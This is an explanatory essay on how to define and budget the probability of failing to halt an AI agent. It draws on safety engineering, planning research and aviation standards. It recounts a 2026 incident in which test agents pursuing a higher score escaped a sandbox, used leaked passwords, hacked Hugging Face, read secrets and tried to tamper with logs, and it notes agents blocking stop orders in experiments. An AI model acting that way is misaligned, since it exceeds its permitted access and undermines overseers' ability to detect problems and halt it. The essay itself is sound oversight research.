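# Setting an acceptable probability of failing to halt an AI agent

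## What does it mean to lose the ability to halt an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system that plans a task and carries it out largely on its own. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, but it also has tools that let it run code, edit files, browse the web, send email or place orders. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. The model only produces text, so its request to send an email has no effect until the program, which is ordinary software with access to the email account, acts on it. People who want to stop an agent can therefore try to make the model stop working on the task, or they can take away what the program needs by revoking its passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its connection.

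Companies that deploy AI agents promise that people can stop them. No stop mechanism works every time, and this promise is harder to keep for agents than for most machines. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside the laboratories' test environments. Nobody can say how often a stop may fail before the risk becomes unacceptable without first defining what counts as a failure.

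### What a halt has to achieve

Halting an agent means bringing it, and every process it has started that could still do harm, to a safe state within the time available. A safe state is one in which people can leave the agent and those processes alone without further harm.

Halting an AI agent takes more than switching off the model. A chemical plant holds heat, pressure and half-finished reactions, so operators shut it down in a fixed order. Cutting its power at the wrong moment can cause the chemical release they wanted to prevent. Perez sees the same problem in agents, because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and someone has to close out each one. An agent stopped halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another may do more damage than one that finishes the job.

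A halt failure occurs when people need to halt an AI agent and it is not stopped in time, whatever the cause. A broken alarm, an engineer who hesitates and an agent that disables its own off switch all count, because the harm to a bystander is the same. Engineers call each occasion that requires a halt a "demand".

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems. The tests ran without some of the safeguards that protect its public products, in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep agents off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report that August, the agents were pursuing a better test score when they got out of the sandbox, picked up passwords that other people had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a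 company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face stopped this intrusion. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and said it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI was the only company that could switch the agents off at their source, but it did not discover that they were its own until 20 July, nine days after the first break-in and four days after the public disclosure. Its test runs had continued for six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended.

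In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Five links that must all hold

For a halt to succeed, someone has to notice the problem, someone with authority has to decide to stop the agent, the command has to arrive, the agent and its subprocesses have to stop, and whatever they started has to reach a safe state in time. Problems occurred at each of these steps in July 2026.

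Detection failed first. The agents were on the internet from 8 July, but the next alert in OpenAI's timeline came on 19 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that the monitoring systems never warned the researchers running the test. OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and maintains that the current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but OpenAI had already analysed this incident when it made the claim, and the next one may look different. Perez describes a harder case for any monitor, in which an agent drifts from its task through steps that each look reasonable.

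Earlier warnings had reached people who could decide whether to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A similar failure is well documented in aviation. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. Sometimes the person who sees the danger has no authority to act. In one of Perez's scenarios, a child is alone in a kitchen where an agent controls an overheating oven, and the child has no account through which to stop it.

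Deciding to halt agents also takes time. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

People can only halt agents they know about. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using that family of research models was shut down. On 29 July, they found one more saved version of the model, with little traffic, and shut it down too.

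Stopping one part of the activity can leave the rest running. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took offline the shared software service that agents had compromised and revoked their credentials. It blocked the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, the agents got back on the internet through a different flaw in the rebuilt service.

The last step in halting an agent is dealing with what it leaves behind. During the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six processes that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 file repositories that had served as message boards. If they had only ended the test runs, the accounts would have stayed open. Other effects can't be reversed, or can't be reversed quickly enough. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent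 would not restart the plants, and the water supply would take days to recover.

### Faults, delays and interference

This story involves three kinds of cause. The first is a fault, such as a saved model missing from the shutdown list or a monitor that fails to raise an alert. The second is human delay, as in the advice of 27 June and the hours lost on 19 July. The third is deliberate interference, where the agent acts to defeat the halt or to corrupt the evidence people would rely on to order one.

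The distinction matters when estimating the probability of failure. Faults and delays happen more or less regardless of the agent's objective, so drills and past records can give some indication of how often they occur. A train, as Perez puts it, resists stopping only through its momentum. But interference by an AI agent would tend to come when a halt threatens its objective, and an agent that recognises a drill may not interfere during it.

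*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry into the July incident by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited in. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board and coordinated for days on tricking the program that scored the test, including attempts to tamper with logs. The agents were after a higher score, but responders consult such logs when they decide whether to stop a run, so altering them weakens the first two links whatever the motive. Perez goes further and takes the incident as proof that agents outside the laboratory now act to defeat the mechanisms meant to hold or halt them. The evidence is clear for holding but thinner for halting, because OpenAI's timeline shows agents repeatedly breaking out of containment but none working to block an order to stop.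 Agents have worked to block such orders in laboratory experiments.

### Stops that nobody needed

The opposite error is the spurious stop, in which a person or an automatic device triggers a halt that wasn't needed. Perez's simplest example is the red button on an escalator. Pressing it without cause can throw riders off their feet, and for years Washington's transit authority didn't advertise its buttons for fear of pranksters. It reversed that policy after an escalator strangled a rider. People can also fail to press the button when it is needed. In February 2026 a man fell at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the escalator's steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died.

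An agent can also stop when it shouldn't. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A stop mechanism that anybody can use is a hazard, so a definition of interruptibility has to specify who may stop the agent. People can also disagree about whether a stop was justified. When a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users, the company objected that nobody had shown any harm.

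OpenAI's new procedure in effect accepts some needless pauses in order to reduce halt failures. If the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company now expects them to pause the activity. An operator could push halt failures close to zero by stopping the agent at the slightest sign of trouble, but the agent would then never finish anything. A halt-failure rate therefore means little without the rate of needless stops.

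### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

The broadest data so far come from Perez, who took about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each case under a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. They recorded whether anything stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nobody did, whether anyone could have. Nothing stopped the system in about 970 of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept for analysis, or roughly 80 percent.

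The obstacle to halting a system depended on what kind of system it was. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone could usually intervene in practice, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and agentic systems, the obstacle was mostly technical, because there was no means of stopping them. Stops also became more common as systems became more autonomous, which is a little surprising. This may only be because a crashed car is easier to notice than a biased score.

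Using two models from rival companies guards against the quirks of either one, but not against errors they share, and models trained on much the same text may share many. Their agreement shows only that they interpret the case reports the same way. Both will miss a shutdown that no report mentions. Whether someone *could* have stopped a system is a hypothetical question that human experts would dispute too.

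A more basic reason not to read the 80 percent as the chance that a halt fails is that the database collects harms. A halt that works before any harm occurs leaves no entry, so most of the successes that belong in the denominator are missing. Many of the cases also involve no agent that anyone could have halted. The study is good evidence that stopping is often nobody's job, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

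### From a principle to a budget

Interruptibility means that authorised people can halt an agent at any point and that the agent does not interfere. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that defines the term more broadly. In that report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make interruptibility one of ten principles. It requires that human operators can "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Developers should build the controls outside the agent's own reasoning and provide different levels of intervention, from slowing the agent down, to isolating it, to ending it permanently. Deployers set the thresholds for intervening, and whoever controls the environment in which the agent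 runs is responsible for reverting its effects when necessary.

That last duty matches the demand for a safe state. But Bengio and colleagues leave open how to retire an agent safely, including its sub-agents and background tasks. They propose controls for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and set aside agents that work exactly as engineered but effectively pursue the wrong goals. Interference would be most worrying from those agents. The principle also states what operators "can" do and what an agent "cannot" do without giving a probability for either.

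A risk budget is the total probability of halt failure that someone accepts over a stated period or amount of work, which the operator divides among the parts of the system. Whoever sets the budget should state its event, unit, evidence and assumptions, and should claim no smaller probability than the evidence supports. Suppose a firm runs a bookkeeping agent and accepts a 2 percent chance per year that the agent is still doing harm ten minutes after it first goes wrong. The firm expects no more than two such emergencies a year. It has run 300 drills, each with a planted fault, and the halt worked every time, so the lowest failure rate it can claim at 95 percent confidence is about 1 percent per emergency. It assumes that real emergencies resemble the drills and that the agent does not interfere. These details give readers specific claims to challenge, which a general assurance that "our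 agents can always be stopped" does not.

When setting an acceptable probability of failure, the definition of failure is the easiest part to fudge. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found a compromised service and took it offline the same day, but the agents were back on the internet less than three days later. The response counts as a success if failure is defined as "responders fail to shut down a compromised service", but as a failure if it is defined as not halting the agents.

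## Over what is the probability counted, and how is it shared among steps?

A probability of failing to halt is meaningful only with a unit of exposure, such as a demand, a task, an hour, a deployment or a whole fleet. For the bookkeeping agent from the previous section, the figure varies greatly with the unit. Its halt fails in at most 1 emergency in 100, and the firm expects no more than two emergencies a year. For illustration, we assume that the agent handles 10,000 tasks a year in 2,000 working hours, and that 500 firms each run a copy. If the failure rate and the number of emergencies are both at their maximum, the following figures all describe the same halt mechanism.

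| Unit of exposure | Chance of a halt failure |
|---|---|
| One demand | 1 in 100 |
| One hour of operation | 1 in 100,000 |
| One task | 1 in 500,000 |
| One firm's deployment, for a year | 1 in 50 |
| The fleet of 500, for a year | over 99.9 percent that at least one halt fails, if the copies fail independently |

A sales brochure would probably give the probability of failing to halt per task. That figure is accurate, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to deal with about ten halt failures a year.

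The natural unit for a halt that people rarely need is the demand, because the halt only has to work when someone calls on it. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, also uses the average probability of failure on demand for functions that are needed no more than about once a year. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains how to derive that probability by dividing the tolerable rate of harmful events by the demand rate. If the firm tolerates one halt failure in 50 years and expects two demands a year, the halt may fail in 1 demand out of 100.

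Some halts have to act frequently. For example, a gate that checks every outgoing payment might stop the agent several times a day. If the gate breaks, the next bad payment arrives within hours, long before a monthly test would reveal the fault. Harm then occurs almost as often as the gate breaks, so the standard switches to the probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

Hours are an awkward measure for AI agents because an agent can take thousands of actions in an hour, and an operator can run a thousand agents at once. Tasks are awkward too, because the operator decides what counts as one. Splitting each job into ten smaller tasks makes the rate per task ten times lower without changing the risk. A probability per deployment fits a firm's decision about whether to run the agent at all, but it needs a stated duration.

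The most useful practice is probably to measure the halt's failure probability per demand, publish the demand rate beside it, and set the limit per deployment or per fleet, so that anyone can work out the other figures. The demand rate needs monitoring as much as the mechanism does. If the bookkeeping agent has twenty emergencies a year where the firm expected two, the halt is just as reliable on each demand, but the yearly chance of a failure rises from 2 percent to about 18 percent.

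### Small chances over many tasks

Let p be the chance of a halt failure in one task, meaning that the task creates a need for a halt and the halt doesn't work. The chance of getting through that task without one is 1 − p. If tasks are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one halt failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one failure is about 9.5 percent over 1,000 tasks, 63 percent over 10,000 and more than 99 percent over 50,000. Runs of 10,000 tasks average one failure, but a failure is not certain in each run because some runs have more than one. Roughly 37 percent have none, another 37 percent have exactly one, and 26 percent have two or more.

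When n times p is well below 1, the formula gives almost exactly n times p, which is accurate enough for most risk budgeting. Dividing the acceptable total probability by n then gives the required rate per task. An operator who wants at most a 1 percent chance of any halt failure in 10,000 tasks needs a failure rate of about 1 in a million per task.

### Copies that fail together

The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is a poor assumption for copies of one AI model. The copies have the same weights, usually the same instructions and often the same stop mechanism, so an input that makes one copy ignore a halt command may well make all of them do the same.

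If each agent in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a halt failure per year, the fleet averages one failure a year, whether the agents fail independently or together. If they fail independently, a typical year has zero, one or two failures, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 9 million. If they all share a single flaw, no halts fail in 999 years out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail at once in the remaining year.

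A limit on the chance of any halt failure in the fleet would wrongly favour agents that fail together, because that chance is 0.1 percent for them and 63 percent for agents that fail separately. Responders can manage one runaway agent, but a thousand at once may be more than anyone can handle. A fleet budget therefore needs to limit how many halts may fail together as well as how often any halt fails.

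Shared flaws also make a clean record less informative. After ten years, the operator of a 1,000-agent fleet may have 10,000 agent-years without a halt failure. That is strong evidence of a low failure rate if the agents fail independently, but if they all fail together, it is only as informative as ten years of running a single agent.

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards or copies fail together because they share a flaw, as a pair of reactor breakers once did. The simplest measure of this is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause shared by all the components. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes on keeping data centres running, gives the example of a system that has ten components, each with a 1 percent probability of failing, and needs only one of them to keep going. If the components fail independently, the chance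 that all ten fail is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 10^20. With a beta factor of only 1 percent, that chance rises to 1 percent of 1 percent, or 1 in 10,000.

With several components in place, the chance that all of them fail is close to the failure probability of a single one times beta, the fraction of failures that have a common cause. Adding another component hardly changes this, but making each component more reliable or the components less alike reduces it. If an agent has three stop mechanisms that each fail in 1 demand out of 100, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, all three will fail together in about 1 demand out of 1,000. Multiplying the three figures gives 1 in a million because it treats the failures as independent.

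The same notes rate kinds of common cause by how easy they are to foresee. A lost power supply or other failed connection is fairly easy to foresee, but a design flaw in every unit is very hard to foresee, usually comes without warning and is hard to design around. A flaw in a model's training would be a design flaw of this kind. It is also hard to see why beta should be small when a monitor runs on the same model as the agent it watches.

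The beta factor simplifies by assuming that a common cause disables every component, though a real one may disable only some. It also assumes that the shared flaw is present from the start, but a trick found by one of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could spread to the rest through the message board they used. Separate sandboxes on an organisation chart are therefore weak evidence that the agents inside them will fail independently.

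### A bound on each step or on the whole plan

The same arithmetic applies within a single task, because an agent's plan may have hundreds of steps, and halting during some of them would do damage. For instance, an agent halfway through moving company records between two databases may be able to stop safely only if it can still undo what it has done.

A chance constraint is a requirement that a stated condition hold with at least a stated probability. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, developed a planner that accepts such requirements from its users. Their example is a small automated aircraft whose passenger wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, see some scenery on the way and keep the risk of entering a storm or a no-fly zone below a chosen limit. For an AI agent, the corresponding condition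 is that a safe state stays within reach. Write R_t for the condition that, at step t, a halt could still bring the agent and everything it has started to a safe state in time. For a plan of N steps, the chance constraint is

Pr(R_1 and R_2 and … and R_N) ≥ 1 − Δ,

where Δ is the risk that the operator accepts for the plan.

This is a joint bound, meaning it covers all the steps together. A stepwise bound is much weaker, because it requires only that Pr(R_t) be at least 1 − δ for each t separately. If each of 200 steps meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, the whole plan may still have a 2 percent chance of losing its safe state at some step. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, argue that the joint form is more meaningful because it limits the risk of the whole mission. Engineers often use the stepwise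 form because it is far easier to compute.

Punishing failure heavily in training or planning is no substitute for a limit on its probability. Ono and colleagues point out that a planner that attaches a large negative score to failure will trade it off against other goods, with no guaranteed limit on how often it happens. Limiting the average penalty from failures doesn't bound their probability either.

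The constraint covers only part of what a halt requires. An agent could keep a safe state within reach throughout while nobody notices that it has gone wrong. Δ is therefore only one share of the risk budget, and the operator has to set aside other shares for detecting the problem, deciding to stop the agent and getting the command through.

### Dividing the total

Boole's inequality, a basic rule of probability, turns a joint bound into separate ones. It states that the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If the chance of losing the safe state at step t is at most δ_t, then the chance of losing it at any point in the plan is at most

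δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_N.

An operator can meet the joint constraint by keeping the sum of the per-step failure probabilities at or below Δ. If Δ is 1 in 10,000 and is split equally among 200 steps, each step is allowed a failure probability of 1 in 2 million.

The rule does not assume independence, which is a great advantage given the shared flaws just described. But it is cautious, because it can count the same loss many times. If an agent loses its way of undoing changes at step 40 and regains it at step 60, that single loss contributes to twenty terms of the sum. Wang and Gros make this objection to stepwise limits in general, because such limits ignore the connection between one moment and the next. On a long mission, the limit for each step comes so close to requiring certainty that it works almost like an absolute ban.

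Splitting the allowed probability equally is also wasteful because steps differ in how much risk they need. Deleting the only copy of a file threatens the safe state far more than reading it does. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), a simulated system has to stay inside two boundaries with a total failure probability of at most 3 percent. Under an equal split, the true probability was far below 3 percent, so the planner gave up performance for more safety than the limit required. A better split brought the true probability very close to the limit.

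Risk allocation aims to find a better division. *Two-stage Optimization Approach to Robust Model Predictive Control* (Ono and Williams, 2008) uses an upper stage to divide the risk and a lower stage to find the best plan under that division, and tests the method on an underwater vehicle that has to choose its depth. Ono and colleagues later explained the idea with the example of a racing driver who accepts a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a wall. Keeping the same distance from the wall everywhere would waste time, so a good driver passes close to it at the corner, where that shortens the route, and stays well clear on the straight, where being close gains nothing.

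*Iterative Risk Allocation*, course notes by Ayton and Levine (2016), describes the procedure. The planner starts with equal shares and finds the best plan that respects them. It then calculates how much risk each step of that plan carries. Steps that use nearly all of their share limit how good the plan can be, while the others have risk left over. The planner takes some of the unused risk, divides it evenly among the steps near their limits, and solves the problem again. It stops when the plan no longer improves, or when all of the steps are near their limits or none are.

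In an invented example, the database job has 200 steps. Of these, 195 only read or copy data, and each has a true risk of 1 in a billion. The other five overwrite or delete records and use their full share of the allowed risk. Every step starts with a share of 1 in 2 million. If the planner takes back half of the unused risk in the first round and divides it among those five, each of their shares rises to about 1 in 100,000. After more rounds, their shares approach 1 in 50,000, forty times the original, and the total for the job is still 1 in 10,000.

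The same reasoning applies to the five links of a halt. It would be odd to demand the same reliability from a network command and a tired engineer deciding whether to stop an expensive run.

There are two reasons to be careful about applying the method to AI agents. First, it requires the true risk of each step. Ayton and Levine can calculate this because they assume a linear system and random disturbances that follow a bell curve of known width, but nobody has a comparable formula for the chance that a language model deletes the wrong table. Second, the risk that an equal split leaves unused serves as a margin for error when the risk estimates are poor. A planner that allocates risk right up to the limit has no such margin, so if its estimates are too low by a factor of three, the true risk is about three times the limit.

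### Plans that branch

An agent's plan usually depends on what it finds out along the way, and the agent often can't be sure what condition it is in. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) developed a search algorithm for that situation, called RAO\*. The planner keeps a probability for each condition the agent might be in and builds a tree of actions and possible observations. For each branch, it estimates the execution risk, which is the chance of breaking a safety constraint from that point on. It discards branches that are too risky and searches the rest for the most rewarding policy.

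The planner uses an estimate of risk that is never too high, so it can safely discard a branch early if the estimate exceeds the limit. But if someone interrupts the search, a plan that exceeds the limit can look acceptable. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example with a risk limit of two thirds. The search stops before it has examined one of the states, whose risk is still estimated at zero. The chosen plan appears to have a risk of one quarter, but its real risk is three quarters. An agent that has to answer quickly will often cut its planning short, so it needs to overestimate the risk of the branches it hasn't examined.

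Researchers also disagree about whether the finished plans from RAO\* are optimal. Santana and colleagues say they are, while *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) argues that they are not always, and that the algorithm gives no bound on how far they fall short. This matters less for a risk budget than the interrupted search does, since a plan that earns too little reward is a much smaller problem than one that exceeds the risk limit.

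### A fresh budget at every replan

Agents rarely carry out a plan as they first wrote it. A language-model agent reads the result of a command and decides again what to do next, and in a long job it may do this a hundred times. Suppose the operator requires every new plan to have at most a 1 percent chance of failure from that point on, and all 100 plans meet that limit. If the agent runs the full 1 percent risk under each plan before replacing it, the chance that the job fails is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

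That is the worst case, and it holds even if the risks aren't independent, as long as each 1 percent takes into account everything that has happened so far. An agent that carries out only the opening steps of each plan before it replans will usually take on less total risk. It is a mistake to describe the whole job as having a 1 percent risk, but an easy one to make, because at each replan the risk ahead is 1 percent and the risks the agent has already survived are in the past.

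The simplest remedy is for the operator to start with 1 percent for the job, subtract the risk of each step as the agent takes it, and limit the next plan's risk to what is left. Fifty steps at 0.01 percent each use up half of this budget, even if nothing goes wrong. This keeps the total within 1 percent provided the agent can finish or stop without further risk once the budget is used up, which is not a safe assumption for an agent that is hard to halt.

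Wang and Gros found a rule that gives the planner more freedom. Before adopting a new plan, the planner calculates the chance that the old plan would still succeed from the current position. The new plan must have at least that chance, or a stated fraction of it. Multiplying those fractions by the original chance of success gives a guaranteed minimum chance of success for the whole mission. If the first plan has a 99.5 percent chance of success and the operator needs 99 percent over 100 plans, each replan may reduce the chance of success by about 1 part in 20,000. The planner can always meet the rule by keeping the old plan.

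Wang and Gros's rule prevents an agent from treating good luck as permission to take more risk. An agent that has got past the dangerous part of its job may have a 99.99 percent chance of finishing safely. With a fresh 1 percent risk budget, it could take new risks until that chance fell to 99 percent. Under the rule, it has to keep nearly all of the safety it has gained. Wang and Gros prove that if the planner sticks to its original policy, the remaining chance of success stays the same on average throughout the mission, with missions that have already failed counted as zero. Missions that are going better than average make up for those that are going worse.

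An average offers little reassurance to someone watching one particular mission. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, compare a guarantee calculated at the start with insurance against a puncture. Once the tyre is flat, the low probability of a puncture is useless, and the driver has to fix the tyre. They criticise control methods that respond to a bad position by planning from a fictitious one, such as the position predicted earlier. Their own method plans from the measured position. If it can't meet the constraints from there, it loosens them as little as possible, and they prove that the need to loosen them fades over time on average.

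The two approaches serve different needs, because whoever approves a job needs the total risk as estimated at the start, while whoever is on duty needs the current risk. An agent that has leaked a password can't keep relying on a calculation made before the leak. But loosening the constraint is more worrying for a halt than for a vehicle, because it can mean changing what counts as a safe state just when the agent can't reach one. If that has to happen, a person should decide it and record it as an overrun of the budget.

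### Filters that keep count

Researchers have built this kind of accounting into shields, software that checks each action an agent chooses and replaces it if it is too dangerous. The original shields were designed to make a bad outcome impossible. Checking one action at a time is enough for that, because a sequence of actions cannot leave the safe region unless one of them does. But almost any useful action carries some tiny risk, so such a shield can block nearly everything.

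Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that relaxing a shield to block only actions that raise the risk by more than a set factor gives no guarantee about the total risk. In one of their examples, the limit is 10 percent, and the shield allows a risky action at the start and another one later. An agent that takes both exceeds the limit. The later action is acceptable only if the agent was careful at the start, so a shield has to take the agent's history into account. Planning also has to take future risk into account, because the best action now depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy, as Ayton and Williams (2018) observe in *Vulcan*.

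Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe agent alone. Suppose the limit is 50 percent and a coin toss puts the agent in one of two situations, each offering a safe action and one that is sure to end badly. An agent that chooses the bad action only after heads stays within the limit, while an agent that chooses it after either result always fails. A shield that sees the bad action chosen after heads can't tell which agent it is dealing with, because it has seen only one toss. It has to block the action, which means interfering with the first agent even though that agent was within the limit. Some unnecessary interventions are therefore unavoidable under any guaranteed limit, however good the engineering.

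Three kinds of shield offer workable compromises. One assumes the agent would behave as dangerously as possible elsewhere, and allows risk only after the agent has acted carefully enough to offset it. In experiments, it was about as restrictive as the original kind. Another assumes the agent would behave as safely as possible elsewhere and blocks only clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. The most promising kind learns from logs of past behaviour or while the agent is running. It keeps risk within the limit throughout and becomes more permissive as it collects examples, though it may need a great many.

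These guarantees hold within a model of the agent's surroundings that must give the probability of each result of each action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a strict bound during and after learning, but only for a finite environment whose safety-relevant behaviour is known. *ProSh* (2025) learns an estimate of risk instead of using such a model, so its guarantee is only as good as that estimate. Its theory also covers only environments without chance events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that estimates the chance that a whole multi-step manoeuvre will end safely, whereas earlier shields of its type looked one or a few steps ahead. In a simulated city, it made training considerably safer without loss of performance.

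An agent with a web browser and a company's passwords works in an environment that nobody has modelled in this way. A shield could still track the remaining risk budget for such an agent, but the amounts it subtracted would be estimates, and the operator would have to reserve part of the budget in case those estimates were too low.

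## Where does aviation's one-in-a-billion target come from, and what does it promise?

Aviation regulators have divided up a total risk in this way since the 1960s. The resulting limit on catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems, about 1 in a billion per flight hour, is probably the best-known safety target in engineering. It covers much less than most passengers would assume, and regulators never meant it to be used on its own, so it is a less obvious benchmark for halting AI agents than it looks.

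### Severity sets the limit

*AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in August 2024, describes one accepted way to meet the FAA's requirements for certifying an airliner's systems in the United States. The manufacturer lists the possible failure conditions, which are harmful states that one or more failures or errors can cause, such as losing every cockpit display in cloud. It then grades each condition by its effects, and the grade determines how often the condition may occur.

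| Severity | Typical effects | Required likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Overloaded crew, a small number of serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
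| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The target is "about" one in a billion, so a calculated 3 in a billion can still pass as extremely improbable. Grading a failure's severity also takes judgement, and the allowed probability is 100 times lower for a catastrophic condition than for a hazardous one. A draft defined the "small number" of deaths in a hazardous condition as one. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that goes with the circular, manufacturers found this too restrictive, and the agency dropped the definition.

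### From one in a million to one in a billion

According to the FAA, British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the rate of severe accidents from all causes at about 1 per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10 percent of them. They concluded that system failures in the new aircraft should cause fewer than 1 severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

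Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

This is the equal split from the previous section, and Boole's inequality guarantees the total only if there are no more than 100 conditions. Nobody had counted them, and Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities admit in *System Design and Analysis* that they assumed the number "arbitrarily".

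The starting rate is uncertain too. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is four per 10 million hours. Regulators then tightened this to one per 10 million because they wanted new aircraft to be safer. The two accounts' starting rates differ by a factor of four, but both end at the same figure, so the target looks more like a policy choice supported by arithmetic than a measurement. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and its values are still those derived for Concorde.

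### What the figure leaves out

The limit applies to one failure condition, averaged over every flight hour of every aircraft of a type. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A condition exactly at the limit has about a 9 percent chance of occurring in that fleet, which fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable" as an event nobody expects during the life of the type. But if the aircraft has 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet is nine. Most conditions are presumably well below the limit. A 2022 draft of the FAA's circular *System Design and Analysis* claimed that cautious assessments more than make up for the cumulative risk across aircraft types and for growth in air traffic, but the final version omits that sentence.

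The figure also leaves out human error. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on errors by pilots or mechanics. If a warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume that the crew responds correctly. It may make a similar assumption about mechanics doing reasonable tasks, but the analysis has to consider the errors they can be expected to make. The analysis does not cover sabotage.

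All of these omissions matter for AI agents. One of the five links in a halt, the decision to stop the agent, usually depends on a person, and aviation's method would not assign that person a failure probability. The method is also of little help when an agent interferes with its own shutdown, because such an agent is closer to a saboteur than to a worn-out part.

The FAA warns that the numbers are not its goals or expectations for accident rates, and that a calculated probability of 1 in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

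### Two rules that don't depend on the number

The first rule is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Designers have to assume that any one component will fail on any flight, and make sure the aircraft survives. The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. The exceptions are narrow. Manufacturers may set aside a failure so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would rule it out, though they may not use probabilities to argue for that. They may generally also set aside a failure that would be catastrophic only in operating or environmental conditions that are themselves extremely remote. They can't rely on a clean record either, because experience of a failure not having occurred, as the JAA observed, "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

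An operator could adopt this rule for AI agents without estimating any probability. Three stop mechanisms that all depend on one password system would count as one. An agent and a monitor that run on the same model would also count as one, unless somebody could show that they don't share the relevant flaw. Where an unhalted agent could kill people, the operator would need an additional, separate way to stop it.

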